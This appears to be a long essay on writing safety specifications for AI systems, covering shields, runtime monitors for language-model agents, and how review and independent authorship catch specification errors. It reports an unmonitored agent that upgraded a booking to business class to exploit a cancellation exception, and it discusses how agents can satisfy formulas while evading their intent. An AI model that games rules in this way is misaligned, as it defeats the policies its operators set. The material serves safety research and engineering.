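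One consequence is that the controller must not open the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because opening it commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. Nobody had to work out this limit by hand. If the model is right, authors can leave such consequences to the software.

A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. Replacing choices also works for a system that has finished training, but the shield then has to stay in place because the learner may still prefer the unsafe action. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation under the model. In one simulation, a shielded car never hit a wall, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The safety guarantee no longer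 holds if something happens that the model excludes, such as a leak that drains the tank at 3 litres a second.

This method gives an odd result for version (c) of the loading-bay rule. A robot that is in the bay when the alarm sounds violates (c) immediately, and the environment can sound the alarm at any step, so the shield would never let the robot in. The result is worse if the model lets the robot send the clearance signal in the same step as the alarm. The shield would then let the robot in, and when the alarm sounded, it would permit the robot only to clear itself.

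Pranger and Könighofer built a less strict shield that tolerates a small risk. To keep an agent out of lava, they needed only a one-line property and a risk threshold, which they set at 1 percent and then at 0.1 percent. The threshold determined how far the agent stayed from the lava. An unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it violated the property throughout training.

Suppose the alarm in the loading bay sounds about once in 10,000 steps and the robot is working 15 steps from the exit. The chance of an alarm before the robot can get out is about 0.15 percent, so the looser threshold lets it work there and the stricter one doesn't. The rule is now usable, but someone has to choose the threshold.

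To reduce the work of modelling, *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses data to find a set of states in which a controller can probably keep the system. A shield filters the actions proposed by any learning algorithm. The set can grow as data come in, but only after a certification test on separate data.

### Separating the goal from the prohibition

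In control engineering, a reach-avoid problem is a task with a destination and a forbidden region. For a robot that carries a box to a shelf, the goal set might contain the positions beside the shelf, and the avoid set every position within a metre of a person. To check that the robot stays out of the avoid set, engineers compute a set that includes every state the robot could get into, and perhaps some that it couldn't. If the two sets don't overlap, the robot cannot enter the avoid set, provided the engineers' model is right. Making the computed set too large may lead them to reject a safe robot but not to accept an unsafe one.

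If the author names the wrong shelf, the box ends up in the wrong place, but people are no less safe. The avoid set also applies to the next task, so it is worth reviewing carefully. The formula must also keep the avoid set separate from the goal. The natural translation, ¬avoid U goal, forbids the robot from coming too close to people only until it reaches the shelf. After that, it may drive into anyone. With (G ¬avoid) ∧ (F goal), the robot must always keep its distance, even after it reaches the shelf.

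The backup-controller design that Ammann recommended requires people to prove even less. Engineers write a simple controller that does one thing, such as braking to a halt, and verify it. They then work out which states are recoverable, meaning the backup could reach safety from them without an accident. Before the learned controller takes each action, a monitor checks that every state the action could lead to is recoverable. If one isn't, the backup takes over. A robot that starts in a recoverable state can therefore always reach safety, and nobody has to prove anything about the learned controller, which may be a huge neural network.

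Suppose a robot moves at 2 metres per second, reacts within 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 1.1 seconds and 1.2 metres to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.65 metres in that time, so the robot can stop in time if everyone is at least 2.85 metres away. The author has to supply only a few numbers, most of which are easy to measure. The person's speed is the least certain. If somebody runs at 5 metres per second, the safe distance is 6.7 metres.

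The design needs a safe state to return to. A stationary robot is usually safe, though not in the loading bay during an alarm. A software agent that has cancelled a customer's old flight but hasn't yet booked the new one may have no safe state, since stopping leaves the customer without a flight and the old seat may be gone. Dalrymple also proposes that AI systems shut down after a limited time, so that they gain little from acquiring power that is useful only later.

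### What an omission costs

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens when an objective leaves out something people value. It describes the world by *L* attributes, each with a lowest possible value. People's true utility rises with every attribute, but a shared resource limit prevents them from having a lot of everything. A designer gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*. The robot then changes the world until the proxy reaches its maximum, or keeps raising it forever if there is no maximum.

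For example, let *x* be how fast a warehouse robot delivers boxes and *y* how much room it leaves for people, on arbitrary scales. The two compete under the limit *x* + *y* ≤ 4. Let true utility be 10 − 2^(−*x*) − 2^(−*y*), so each extra unit of either attribute is worth half as much as the one before. The robot starts at *x* = 1 and *y* = 3, and its objective includes only *x*.

| Speed (*x*) | Room for people (*y*) | True utility |
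|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 8.94 |
| 6 | −2 | 5.98 |
| 8 | −4 | −6.00 |
| 14 | −10 | −1,014 |

The robot helps people at first and then harms them more and more. Only a lower limit on *y* can stop this. If *y* cannot fall below 1, people end up no worse off than they started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot settles in some final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. They also proved that any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level if two conditions hold. A missing attribute must be able to fall far enough, and for every level of utility, the set of possible states that give people at least that much must be closed and bounded. Roughly, the second condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

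The condition holds if, among other things, the benefit per unit of resources from adding a little more of an attribute falls towards zero as the attribute grows, as it does in the example. If utility were instead *x* + *y*, the robot could trade one for the other for ever without making people worse off.

One remedy they analysed is to stop the robot from changing any attribute that its objective leaves out. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. In the example, *y* would stay at 3 and the robot could do nothing, because there are no spare resources. The robot must also leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed.

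The other remedy is to let people revise the objective, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This isn't guaranteed to help if the robot may ruin an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one. But utility improves if the robot wastes nothing, people always name the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, and the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the objective. In the example, people would name *x* and switch the robot off at *x* = 2, where both attributes matter equally.

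If people repeatedly name the most and least important attributes, and the robot leaves the others unchanged, the process leads to the best possible state. People don't have to write down all their values in advance, but they do have to know at each moment how much each attribute matters, and the robot must not interfere with their revisions.

A prohibition solves the two-attribute problem more easily. If the robot maximises *x* but must keep *y* at 2 or above, it stops at the best state, and nobody has to decide how much speed a given amount of room is worth. Even a poorly chosen minimum of 0 limits the damage, leaving utility at 8.94.

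But suppose a third attribute, quiet for the neighbours, competes for the same resources and nobody has listed it. The robot will keep *y* at 2 and sacrifice as much quiet as it can. If a list omits a harm, any robot whose goal makes that harm useful can still cause it, and the listed prohibitions may make the harm more attractive by closing off other ways to reach the goal. A robot that gains nothing from noise has no reason to make more of it. A list of prohibitions is therefore much safer with a modest goal than with one the robot pursues without limit.

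### How long the list gets

Short lists of safety constraints work best where people can measure each hazard and know its safe limit. In Dalrymple's example, nobody has to understand music to protect listeners' hearing, because keeping the sound below 80 decibels is enough. That rule doesn't protect the neighbours' sleep. Rules against collisions, excess voltage and logins without credentials can also be short.

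Even narrow office jobs need larger specifications. In *Soteria* (2026), He, Desai and colleagues wrote formulas for language-model agents in three domains. This took a few hours per domain, mostly spent reading the policies and checking formulas that a language model had drafted. They corrected some formulas and added missing ones. The last column of the table assumes errors in 2 percent of clauses.

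| Task | Clauses | Chance of at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Staying out of lava | 1 | 2% |
| Water tank | 4 | 8% |
| Airline customer service | 24 | 38% |
| Retail customer service | 33 | 49% |
| Files, databases, email and similar work | 41 | 56% |

In one airline test, a customer asked an agent working without a monitor to cancel two bookings. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, if it has cancelled the flight, or if the ticket is business class or insured. The agent upgraded one booking to business class and then cancelled it. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, and note that their monitor would have blocked the cancellation until the agent checked that the customer hadn't flown yet. But an agent could upgrade the booking, look it up again, make that check and then cancel without violating any of their 24 formulas as printed.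 The formulas include no rule against upgrading in order to cancel, and such a rule seems unnecessary until an agent has a reason to upgrade.

Another formula is weaker than its English description. The description sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount in either case.

Authors can write fewer clauses by making each one broader, but this makes the agent less useful. One of the office-work rules forbids deleting data files such as spreadsheets and PDFs. A user who wants to delete old spreadsheets would need an exception for files they choose, and their colleagues may then want that exception to exclude shared files. The airline's cancellation rule already consists mostly of exceptions, and the agent used one of them to get around the rule.

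He and colleagues' results show some of this downside. Without a monitor, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of 43 office tasks, but broke rules in eight of them. With *Soteria* it completed eight and broke no rules. Whether this was an improvement depends on how much the rules mattered. One rule required the agent to read every file back after writing it, which is sensible but not always important.

In customer service, the same model completed more tasks with *Soteria* than without it, 88 percent compared with 64 percent for the airline. But besides blocking actions, *Soteria* gives the agent a verified plan, which it assembles from ready-made procedures for jobs such as cancelling a booking. A person or program has to write those procedures too.

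Prohibitions alone often leave such agents stuck. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) found in *MENTOR* that agents kept repeating calls that a monitor had blocked. In their travel example, the agent must check the distance before booking and may not book a flight for a trip under 500 km. An agent could satisfy both rules by checking the distance and then stopping, so Anand and colleagues added a formula that requires a booking to succeed eventually, which puts the task goal back into the specification. With their shield, which also suggests what to do next, GPT-5.4 mini got 77 percent of the tasks in one domain right on all five attempts, up from 62 percent.

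### Defining harm

Nobody can list every hazard for a general assistant, so the obvious rule is that it must not cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this rule requires formal definitions of harm and causation. They consider both hard to formalise, although Beckers and colleagues, among others, have proposed ways to do so.

Definitions of harm usually start by comparing an action *a* with a default action *d*, such as doing nothing. If *U* measures how well things turn out for a person, the harm *a* does to them is max(0, *U*(*d*) − *U*(*a*)), or how much worse off they are than they would have been under the default. A specification can require this number to be zero or limit its expected value. Since nobody can observe what would have happened under the default, the world model has to supply it.

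Suppose a chatbot tells a user to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine, and the user takes it and gets ill. If the chatbot had refused to answer, the user would have found the same wrong dose on the first website they looked at. The user is no worse off than under the default of refusing, so by this definition the chatbot did no harm. Many people would disagree, since the user was following the chatbot's advice. A defender of the definition could reply that the rule should cover only outcomes the chatbot can change. To count this case as harm, the definition would need a test for when an action causes an injury, and philosophers have argued about that for decades.

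Whether a reply counts as harmful also depends on the default it is compared with. Suppose a user mentions chest pain while asking for a recipe, and the chatbot replies with only the recipe. The reply is harmful if the default is to tell the user to call an ambulance, but not if the default is to say nothing. Authors would need to choose a sensible default for each kind of situation, which makes the specification long again.

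A strict ban on harm would rule out most medicine. If a drug cures 99 patients in 100 and harms the other, an assistant that must never risk harming anyone can't recommend it. The specification's author could allow small risks to patients who consent, and larger ones if those patients would otherwise die. These exceptions are reasonable, but the author then has to define consent too.

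## Whether review finds the errors

Even a specification that only forbids things needs thresholds, exceptions and definitions, and its author will get some of them wrong. The usual remedy is to have other people read it. How much this helps depends on the detection rate, the share of errors that a reviewer or method finds.

### How a formal inspection works

Fagan set out the standard procedure in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* in 1976, while working at IBM. A team usually has four members. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, runs the inspection. The others are the program's designer, the programmer who turns the design into code, and a tester.

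After an overview, each member studies the documents alone, with a list of the most common kinds of error from recent inspections. Then the team meets. One member, usually the programmer, paraphrases every piece of logic, and the others interrupt when they see an error. The moderator writes it down and moves on, leaving the author to fix it later. Afterwards the moderator checks every correction, and if more than 5 percent of the text has changed, the team inspects all of it again. Meetings last two hours at most, since teams find fewer errors after that.

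Paraphrasing should work well for temporal logic. If an author explained version (b) of the loading-bay rule as "the robot stays out until clearance, if any comes", anyone who understood U would notice the mistake. But the team needs someone who does, and even the researchers in Greenman and colleagues' study sometimes misread formulas.

Fagan reports that inspections of a 4,439-line program at the insurance company Aetna found 82 percent of all the errors discovered by six months after release. In a systems-programming project, inspections found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development.

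Fagan counted as an error anything that kept a program from producing the expected or specified results, so inspectors could compare the program with a document that described what it should do. Reviewers of a specification often lack this advantage. Reviewers of the loading-bay formula can compare it with the English rule, but no document lists everything the site manager cares about.

### What one reader finds

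People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. Panko puts the detection rate for one person inspecting code at 20 to 40 percent, although an earlier paper of his gave 40 to 60 percent. In nine spreadsheet experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, the average detection rate was 60 percent.

Detection rates for individual errors vary widely around these averages. In one experiment that Panko describes, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors of varying difficulty. Fewer than 10 percent found each of the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. In his earlier paper, Panko gives rough detection rates by type of error: 85 to 99 percent for slips such as typing mistakes, 40 to 60 percent for wrong formulas, and about zero for errors in the overall model, which include omissions and incorrect requirements.

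Omissions are the hardest errors to find. A reviewer can check a clause by asking whether it is true, but to notice a missing clause they need their own idea of what the text should contain. If the author left something out because they misunderstood the situation, a reviewer who learned about the situation from the author will probably misunderstand it too.

Evidence from working spreadsheets fits this explanation. In *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008), auditors found 483 separate mistakes, of which only 13 were omissions. Omissions were a much larger share of the errors in Panko's laboratory studies. Professionals may leave out less than students do, but the auditors also had no contact with the people who built the spreadsheets, so they often could not have known what was missing. Automated tests found none of the 13 omissions. The auditors found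 eight from maps of the worksheets' layout and five by reading formulas.

Knowledge of the subject seems to help reviewers more than knowledge of the tool. Powell and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with accounting expertise found more spreadsheet errors than others, while people with spreadsheet expertise only found them faster. This suggests that the site manager should be one of the reviewers, even if someone has to explain the formula first.

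Checklists also help. Just over half the errors in Fagan's Aetna inspections were logic errors, and most of these were things missing from the design. His checklists are mostly questions about what might be missing, such as whether the program tests every default value. For temporal rules, a checklist could include the question of whether the system might already be in the forbidden state when the rule starts to apply. That question would expose the gap in version (c) and in every rule of the same form. But someone has to notice the gap before they can add it to the list.

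### What several readers find

If each reviewer finds an error with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance that all *k* reviewers miss it is (1 − *d*)ᵏ. With a detection rate of 30 percent, four reviewers together miss 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent, of the errors.

This assumes that every error is equally easy to find. If each reviewer instead has a 60 percent chance of finding each error in one half and no chance of finding any in the other half, the average detection rate is still 30 percent, but additional reviewers help much less.

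| Reviewers | Errors missed if all are equally easy to find | Errors missed if half are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 58% |
| 4 | 24% | 51% |
| 8 | 6% | 50% |

Real teams' results fall between these two columns. Panko reports that groups find 70 to 80 percent of software errors. If three to five people each independently found 40 to 60 percent, together they would find at least 78 percent and usually more than 90.

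It is also unclear how much the meeting contributes. Fagan thought reviewers found most errors in the meeting and few while preparing. *Software Quality Engineering* (Tian, 2007) summarises later findings that reviewers detect most defects during preparation and use the meeting to combine their lists. Porter et al. randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers, from a pool of 11 experienced developers, to pieces of commercial code. Differences in who reviewed the code, who wrote it and the code itself accounted for much more of the variation in defects found than how the inspection was organised. The choice of reviewers therefore probably matters more than the procedure.

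### Estimating how many errors are left

After a review, the author needs to know how many errors remain. Fagan's method estimates this from the detection rate in earlier inspections. If teams usually find half the errors and this team found 10, about 10 are left. But the estimate requires a record of earlier inspections and the errors they missed, which few specification authors have.

Another method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that the second reviewer detects about 50 percent of errors. That reviewer's 10 errors should then be about half of the total, so the specification contains about 20. Together the reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 errors, so about 4 remain.

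The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the reviewers' findings had 5 errors in common, the estimate would be 7 remaining errors, and if they had 7 in common, it would be 2.

Shared blind spots are a more serious problem because they make the estimate too low. Suppose the specification also contains 10 omissions that neither reviewer could have noticed. Neither list would change, and the method would still give 4 remaining errors when there were 14. Capture-recapture can only count errors that reviewers have some chance of finding. Errors that are obvious to both reviewers also make the estimate too low, since they lengthen the shared list and make both people look more thorough than they are.

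The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on timing and the other on permissions, they will find few of the same errors even if each finds nearly everything in their own area. An author who uses this method should ask both reviewers to look for every kind of error.

### Reviewing requirements

Kelly, Sherif and Hops, in *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, studied 203 inspections at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory between 1987 and 1990. Most covered documents, and only 16 percent covered code. An average inspection involved five people, covered 35 pages and found about 17 defects, four of them serious enough to make the system fail or miss a requirement.

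Requirements had the most defects per page, about 1.7 on the curve that Kelly and colleagues fitted to their data, compared with 0.3 for code. Lack of clarity was among the most common types of defect, and a formal language would remove some of it. Missing content was also common, and a formal language doesn't supply it.

These figures count the defects reviewers found, and nobody knows how many they missed. When a later inspection found an older mistake in the requirements, the inspectors passed it to another board, and Kelly and colleagues did not track what happened to it. The data therefore show that requirements contain many errors reviewers can find, but not what share of the errors they catch.

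### When people prove things about a text that others have reviewed

*Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, by King, Hammond and colleagues, describes a British project in which reviewers of a formal specification missed many faults. The company Praxis built a system that tells a ship's crew whether conditions are safe for helicopters to land or take off. Its specification, about 300 pages long, combined English with Z, a formal notation based on set theory. The development team and an independent team had both formally reviewed the Z text before two engineers began to prove things about it. The engineers then found 50 faults in it. Over the same period and with similar effort, the independent team wrote about 300 pages of test cases from the same text and found four faults.

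Most of the proofs checked that each operation had a defined result in every situation in which it might run. King and colleagues classify 32 of the faults that this kind of proof exposed:

- 11 operations contradicted themselves or a general rule of the system.
- 7 left out a case, such as an attempt to raise a value above its upper limit.
- 4 ignored the order of events, such as whether the user had already made a selection.
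- 6 specified the wrong behaviour.
- 4 were too loose and left some values open.

In about four of the contradictions, the general rule was too strict because its author had not thought of legitimate situations in which it would fail. Version (c) has the same flaw, since it does not allow for a robot that is in the bay when the alarm sounds. Proof can therefore find some of the omissions that readers most often miss, but only when the omission makes the text contradict itself.

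A computer could in principle have exposed the first 22 faults, because a proof of the specification as written would fail. The proof didn't reveal the last 10. The engineers noticed those because they had to understand exactly what the Z meant, and saw that it wasn't what they expected. People lose this chance to notice faults if machines write the proofs and nobody reads them, as with the xv6 kernel.

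Some errors survived both the reviews and the proofs. King and colleagues say that faults found when the whole system was tested often came from the requirements themselves or from mistakes in translating them into Z. They don't report how many faults the original reviewers found, so we can't calculate a detection rate from the 50 either. Still, the 50 show that two formal reviews can leave dozens of errors in a specification of this length.

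### The discipline of writing formally

People also find errors by rewriting an informal specification in a formal language. *Formal Specification of a Voice Communication System Used in Air Traffic Control*, by Hörl and Aichernig, reports 64 defects found this way. Anthony Hall, who led Praxis's work on another air-traffic system, explains that writing a formal description forces authors to ask questions they would otherwise put off until coding. Because the 64 defects were found during writing, they don't show how many errors a reviewer would find in the resulting formal text.

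Hall's system, CDIS, displays flight and weather information to London's air-traffic controllers. Praxis gave its records to outside researchers, and Pfleeger and Hatton (1997) assessed the results in *Investigating the influence of formal methods*. According to a summary by Tian (2014), in *Empirical Software Engineering*, formal methods made little difference overall to faults before delivery, but the results were better in unit testing and after delivery. Tian also mentions the code's simple, independent components and other good engineering practices used alongside the formal methods, so the better results can't be credited entirely to either review or formalising.

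A specification can be precise enough for a computer and still be hard for people to review, as the CDIS specification was. According to Finney (1998), it had 1,200 pages in three parts, each with its own notation. People had difficulty getting an overview once all three parts were finished, and they found the core part hard to read because it had too few comments in ordinary language.

Finney is also sceptical of IBM's much-quoted claim that code specified in Z for one of its products had 2.5 times fewer problems in its first eight months with customers. Much of the code in the comparison was probably old, and IBM didn't make clear whether both kinds of code had gone through the same inspections and tests.

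The Tokeneer project, in which Praxis built a secure entry system for the US National Security Agency, has the best record. AdaCore reports that the system's 9,939 lines of code took 260 person-days and that four defects had been found since delivery. That is 0.4 per thousand lines, compared with one to three in well-tested professional software. But the engineers also wrote the specification in Z and used semi-formal verification, so the figure reflects the whole process rather than review alone, which they carried out at every stage. Praxis Critical Systems' *Security by Construction Engineering Software to Exceed EAL5* (2004) also shows that devices such as the alarm were simulated, so there was little chance of finding a mistaken requirement through real-world use.

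### Machines as reviewers

Chechik, Kang and colleagues write in *Specification Engineering*, the report of a September 2025 seminar, that people understand little about how to check that a specification reflects what its user wants. They think new methods for checking this are crucial if language models are to draft specifications.

AI agents can already do one kind of review, as in the *Vero* audit. Agents there have to prove each fault they report, so nobody has to sort through their mistaken suspicions. But they can only prove faults that follow from the formal text. Since (c) is consistent with a robot that gives itself clearance, they could not prove that this is a fault.

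A model that reads the text and comments on it could look for more than provable faults. It could put every question on a checklist to every clause, which would tire a human team. Its value would depend on how many of its warnings were right. When Powell and colleagues used older software to flag suspicious spreadsheet cells, 90 percent of the flags were false alarms, and the software still missed 64 percent of the cells that contained errors. Like a human reader, a model that knows only what the author wrote would also have trouble finding omissions.

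Reviewers also have to explain errors to the author. In a study that Alcino Cunha presented at the seminar, students learning to write specifications received various kinds of hints. Only hints that gave the exact location of an error improved their immediate performance, and students sometimes struggled to understand counterexamples. Ammann's plan to show authors the surprising consequences of their text could have the same problem, though a site manager may understand a robot stuck in a loading bay more easily than a student understands a diagram.

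### Cost and length

Review takes little time per error found. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, finding a defect took 1.1 staff hours and fixing it took half an hour, whereas fixing one during formal testing took 5 to 17 hours. Powell's auditors spent about 20 minutes per mistake. In the helicopter project, the table *Fault Breakdown* attributes 16 percent of all faults to the Z proofs, which took 2.5 percent of the effort. The project had 330 faults and took 19 person-years, so the proofs took about two working days per fault, compared with about twenty for unit testing.

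Reading time grows in proportion to length. For planning, Fagan allows each person an hour to prepare 125 lines of code and the team an hour to inspect 150. At that rate, four people would need about 59 person-hours for 1,000 lines, and about 1,500 for the 26,000 lines that people have to trust in the proof of Signal's code. That is less than a person-year, though formal definitions are probably slower to read than ordinary code.

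Reading faster is a poor way to save time. Kelly and colleagues found that inspections covering more pages caught fewer defects per page, and they recommended a limit of 40 pages per inspection. Long texts therefore need many sessions, and the team may miss a conflict between a clause it reads in the first session and one it reads in the twentieth.

Longer texts also need more reviewers. Suppose an author gets 2 percent of clauses wrong and wants an average of at most 0.1 mistakes to remain after review. If each reviewer independently finds 30 percent of the mistakes, 100 clauses need nine reviewers and 1,000 clauses need fifteen. An organisation deploying a dangerous system could afford fifteen reviewers. But if one mistake in ten is of a kind that no reviewer would notice, about two will remain in the 1,000 clauses however many people read them.

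## Whether independent authors catch each other's errors

A reviewer who works from the author's text easily adopts the author's assumptions, which someone who has never seen the text might not make. An organisation could therefore ask two or more people to formalise the same requirement separately and then compare their formulas. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an early attempt by Ramamoorthy and colleagues, who used two independent specifications in a formal language, checked mathematically whether they were consistent, and repaired the faults this exposed before anyone wrote the programs.

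Comparison helps only if separate authors make separate mistakes. Researchers have studied whether they do mostly with programs.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. A computer then runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Swedish railways used a simpler form of this, running two separately written signalling programs and turning the lights red if they disagreed. Engineers hope that the versions will fail independently. If they do, two versions that each fail on one input in 1,000 should fail together on only one in a million.

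Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 students at two American universities about 3,000 miles apart. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar points, evaluates 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities exposed by an earlier experiment. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all of them.

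The researchers then ran each program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a trusted program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. If programs with those failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more of the students' programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

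To test whether chance could explain this, Knight and Leveson calculated the probability *P* that at least two programs would fail on the same input if the programs failed independently. Under that assumption, the number of joint failures *K* over *n* inputs should be close to *nP*, with a standard deviation of √(*nP*(1 − *P*)). The observed number was 100.5 standard deviations above the expected one, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

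About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. In one case, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, and some students did so by calculating the angle at one of the points. They remembered that the points are in line if the angle is 0 but forgot the case where it is 180 degrees, which happens when the chosen point lies between the other two. Whoever wrote version (c) of the loading-bay rule made the same sort of mistake by picturing only a robot that is outside when the alarm sounds.

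Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment's student programmers had followed a casual process with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

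Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had counted identical faults and never tested whether the programs failed independently. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The six-language team also worked from a 64-page specification that prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. A later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

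*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives a better reason for caution about the size of the effect. The launch program combines many conditions with "or", which hides a mistake in one condition whenever another condition is true. Unrelated mistakes therefore tend to show up on the same inputs. Bishop thinks the program may be close to a worst case for this kind of masking, but masking doesn't explain why students at both universities made the same mistakes.

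Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that majority votes among three of the 27 programs were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups of three did worse than some single programs.

### Why separate authors fail on the same items

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even when nobody communicates. Their model carries over directly to requirements. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that an author picked at random gets requirement *x* wrong. Two authors working separately both get it wrong with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all requirements, the chance that both err is

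E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen author gets a given item wrong. The probability that two authors working separately both get a random item wrong is the square of the mean of θ, which is what it would be if their errors were independent, plus the variance of θ. Eckhardt and Lee proved that errors are independent only if θ is the same for practically every item. If some requirements are harder than others, authors will share more errors than they would if their errors were independent.

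Suppose that 90 percent of requirements are easy, with θ = 1 percent, and 10 percent are hard, with θ = 31 percent. The average error rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 31 = 4 percent. If the two authors' errors were independent across all requirements, both would err on 0.16 percent of them. They actually both err on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.31², or about 0.97 percent, which is six times higher. When one author makes a mistake, the requirement is probably hard, and the other author has a 24 percent chance of making a mistake on it too.

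The table shows how many of 1,000 clauses every author would get wrong.

| Authors | If errors were independent | With easy and hard requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.9 |

A second author still helps a lot. If comparison exposes every clause that only one author got wrong, and somebody corrects each one, at most about 10 of the 40 mistakes remain. A reviewer who finds 30 percent of mistakes would leave 28. Comparison would also expose any clause that both authors got wrong in different ways. But wrong formulas are often similar. In Greenman and colleagues' first class, about a third of the wrong answers lacked an "always".

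In this model, extra authors don't help with a requirement that everybody would miss, for which θ is 1. An organisation can't tell from the finished formulas how many such requirements it has. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that for systems that must almost never fail, no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence.

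### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to authors who use different methods and so find different things hard. If θ_A and θ_B are the error chances under methods A and B, the chance that both authors err is

E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two authors could share fewer errors than independence predicts. Suppose each author again finds a tenth of the requirements hard, but no requirement is hard for both. Both then err on 0.07 percent of requirements. If half of each author's hard requirements are also hard for the other, both err on 0.52 percent.

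The covariance between independent authors' errors is probably positive in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment with planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues add that a very different second method may be so much worse on average that having both authors use the better method would work better.

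For temporal rules, one author might write LTL while another draws the automaton. The second author would have to decide what happens in the *waiting* state if clearance never comes, a question the first could overlook when using "until". But neither method would prompt anyone to ask who sent the clearance signal. Kelly and Avizienis had programmers work from specifications in three languages, all written by one person. Knight and Leveson considered these specifications only syntactically independent, since the writer could have carried any misunderstanding of the requirement into all three.

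Bishop describes a more specific way for authors to avoid sharing errors. In one pair of programs, a fault in one version could only produce a wrong 1, and the corresponding fault in the other could only produce a wrong 0, so the two never gave the same wrong answer. Specification authors could do something similar by having one person describe the traces to forbid and another the traces to allow. They would then have to decide how to treat any trace that fit both descriptions or neither.

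### Comparing two formulas

Software can compare two LTL formulas, φ and ψ, on every possible trace, whereas programmers usually compare programs by running them on a sample of inputs. The software searches for a trace that one formula accepts and the other rejects, that is, one that satisfies (φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ). If such a trace exists, the software returns it. Otherwise the formulas are equivalent.

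*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) does something similar for numerical requirements. In its example, three formalisations of one temperature range differ only in whether they include the end points. The solver returns 33 °C and 40 °C as cases where they differ, and whoever wrote the requirement can then state whether the range includes each one.

For the loading bay, the result depends on which formulas the two authors happen to write.

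| The two formulas | A trace on which they differ |
|---|---|
| (a) and (b) | The alarm sounds at step 3 and the robot enters at step 4 |
| (b) and (c) | The alarm sounds, the robot stays out, and clearance never comes |
| (c) and a version of (c) whose duty starts one step later | The robot is in the bay at step 3, when the alarm sounds, and has left by step 4 |
| (b) and (b) | None |
| (c) and (c) | None |

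The site manager doesn't need to read LTL for the first three rows, because somebody describes the trace in English and asks whether the robot did anything wrong. But nobody will ask about the robot that is already in the bay unless an author has thought of that case, perhaps by accident. If one author in ten would think of it, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of five independent authors will.

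In the last two rows, the software reports that the formulas are equivalent, although both are wrong. Two authors would get this result with (b) if they both read "until" as a promise that clearance will come. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* treats a requirement as unambiguous if all the formalisations agree. This is reasonable for sorting requirements, but agreement does not prove anything about what people want.

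Comparing the formulas in the table would not expose the robot that clears itself, because they all use the proposition *clear*. Authors must share a vocabulary before software can compare their formulas, but giving everyone a list of propositions also commits them to treating clearance as a signal. The six-language experiment had a similar problem, because its designers required all the programs to output certain intermediate results for comparison, which restricted how people could write them. It would be better to let each author choose propositions first and then compare the definitions. One author might define *clear* as a message on the network and another as a supervisor turning a key, and that difference would raise the question of whether the robot can clear itself.

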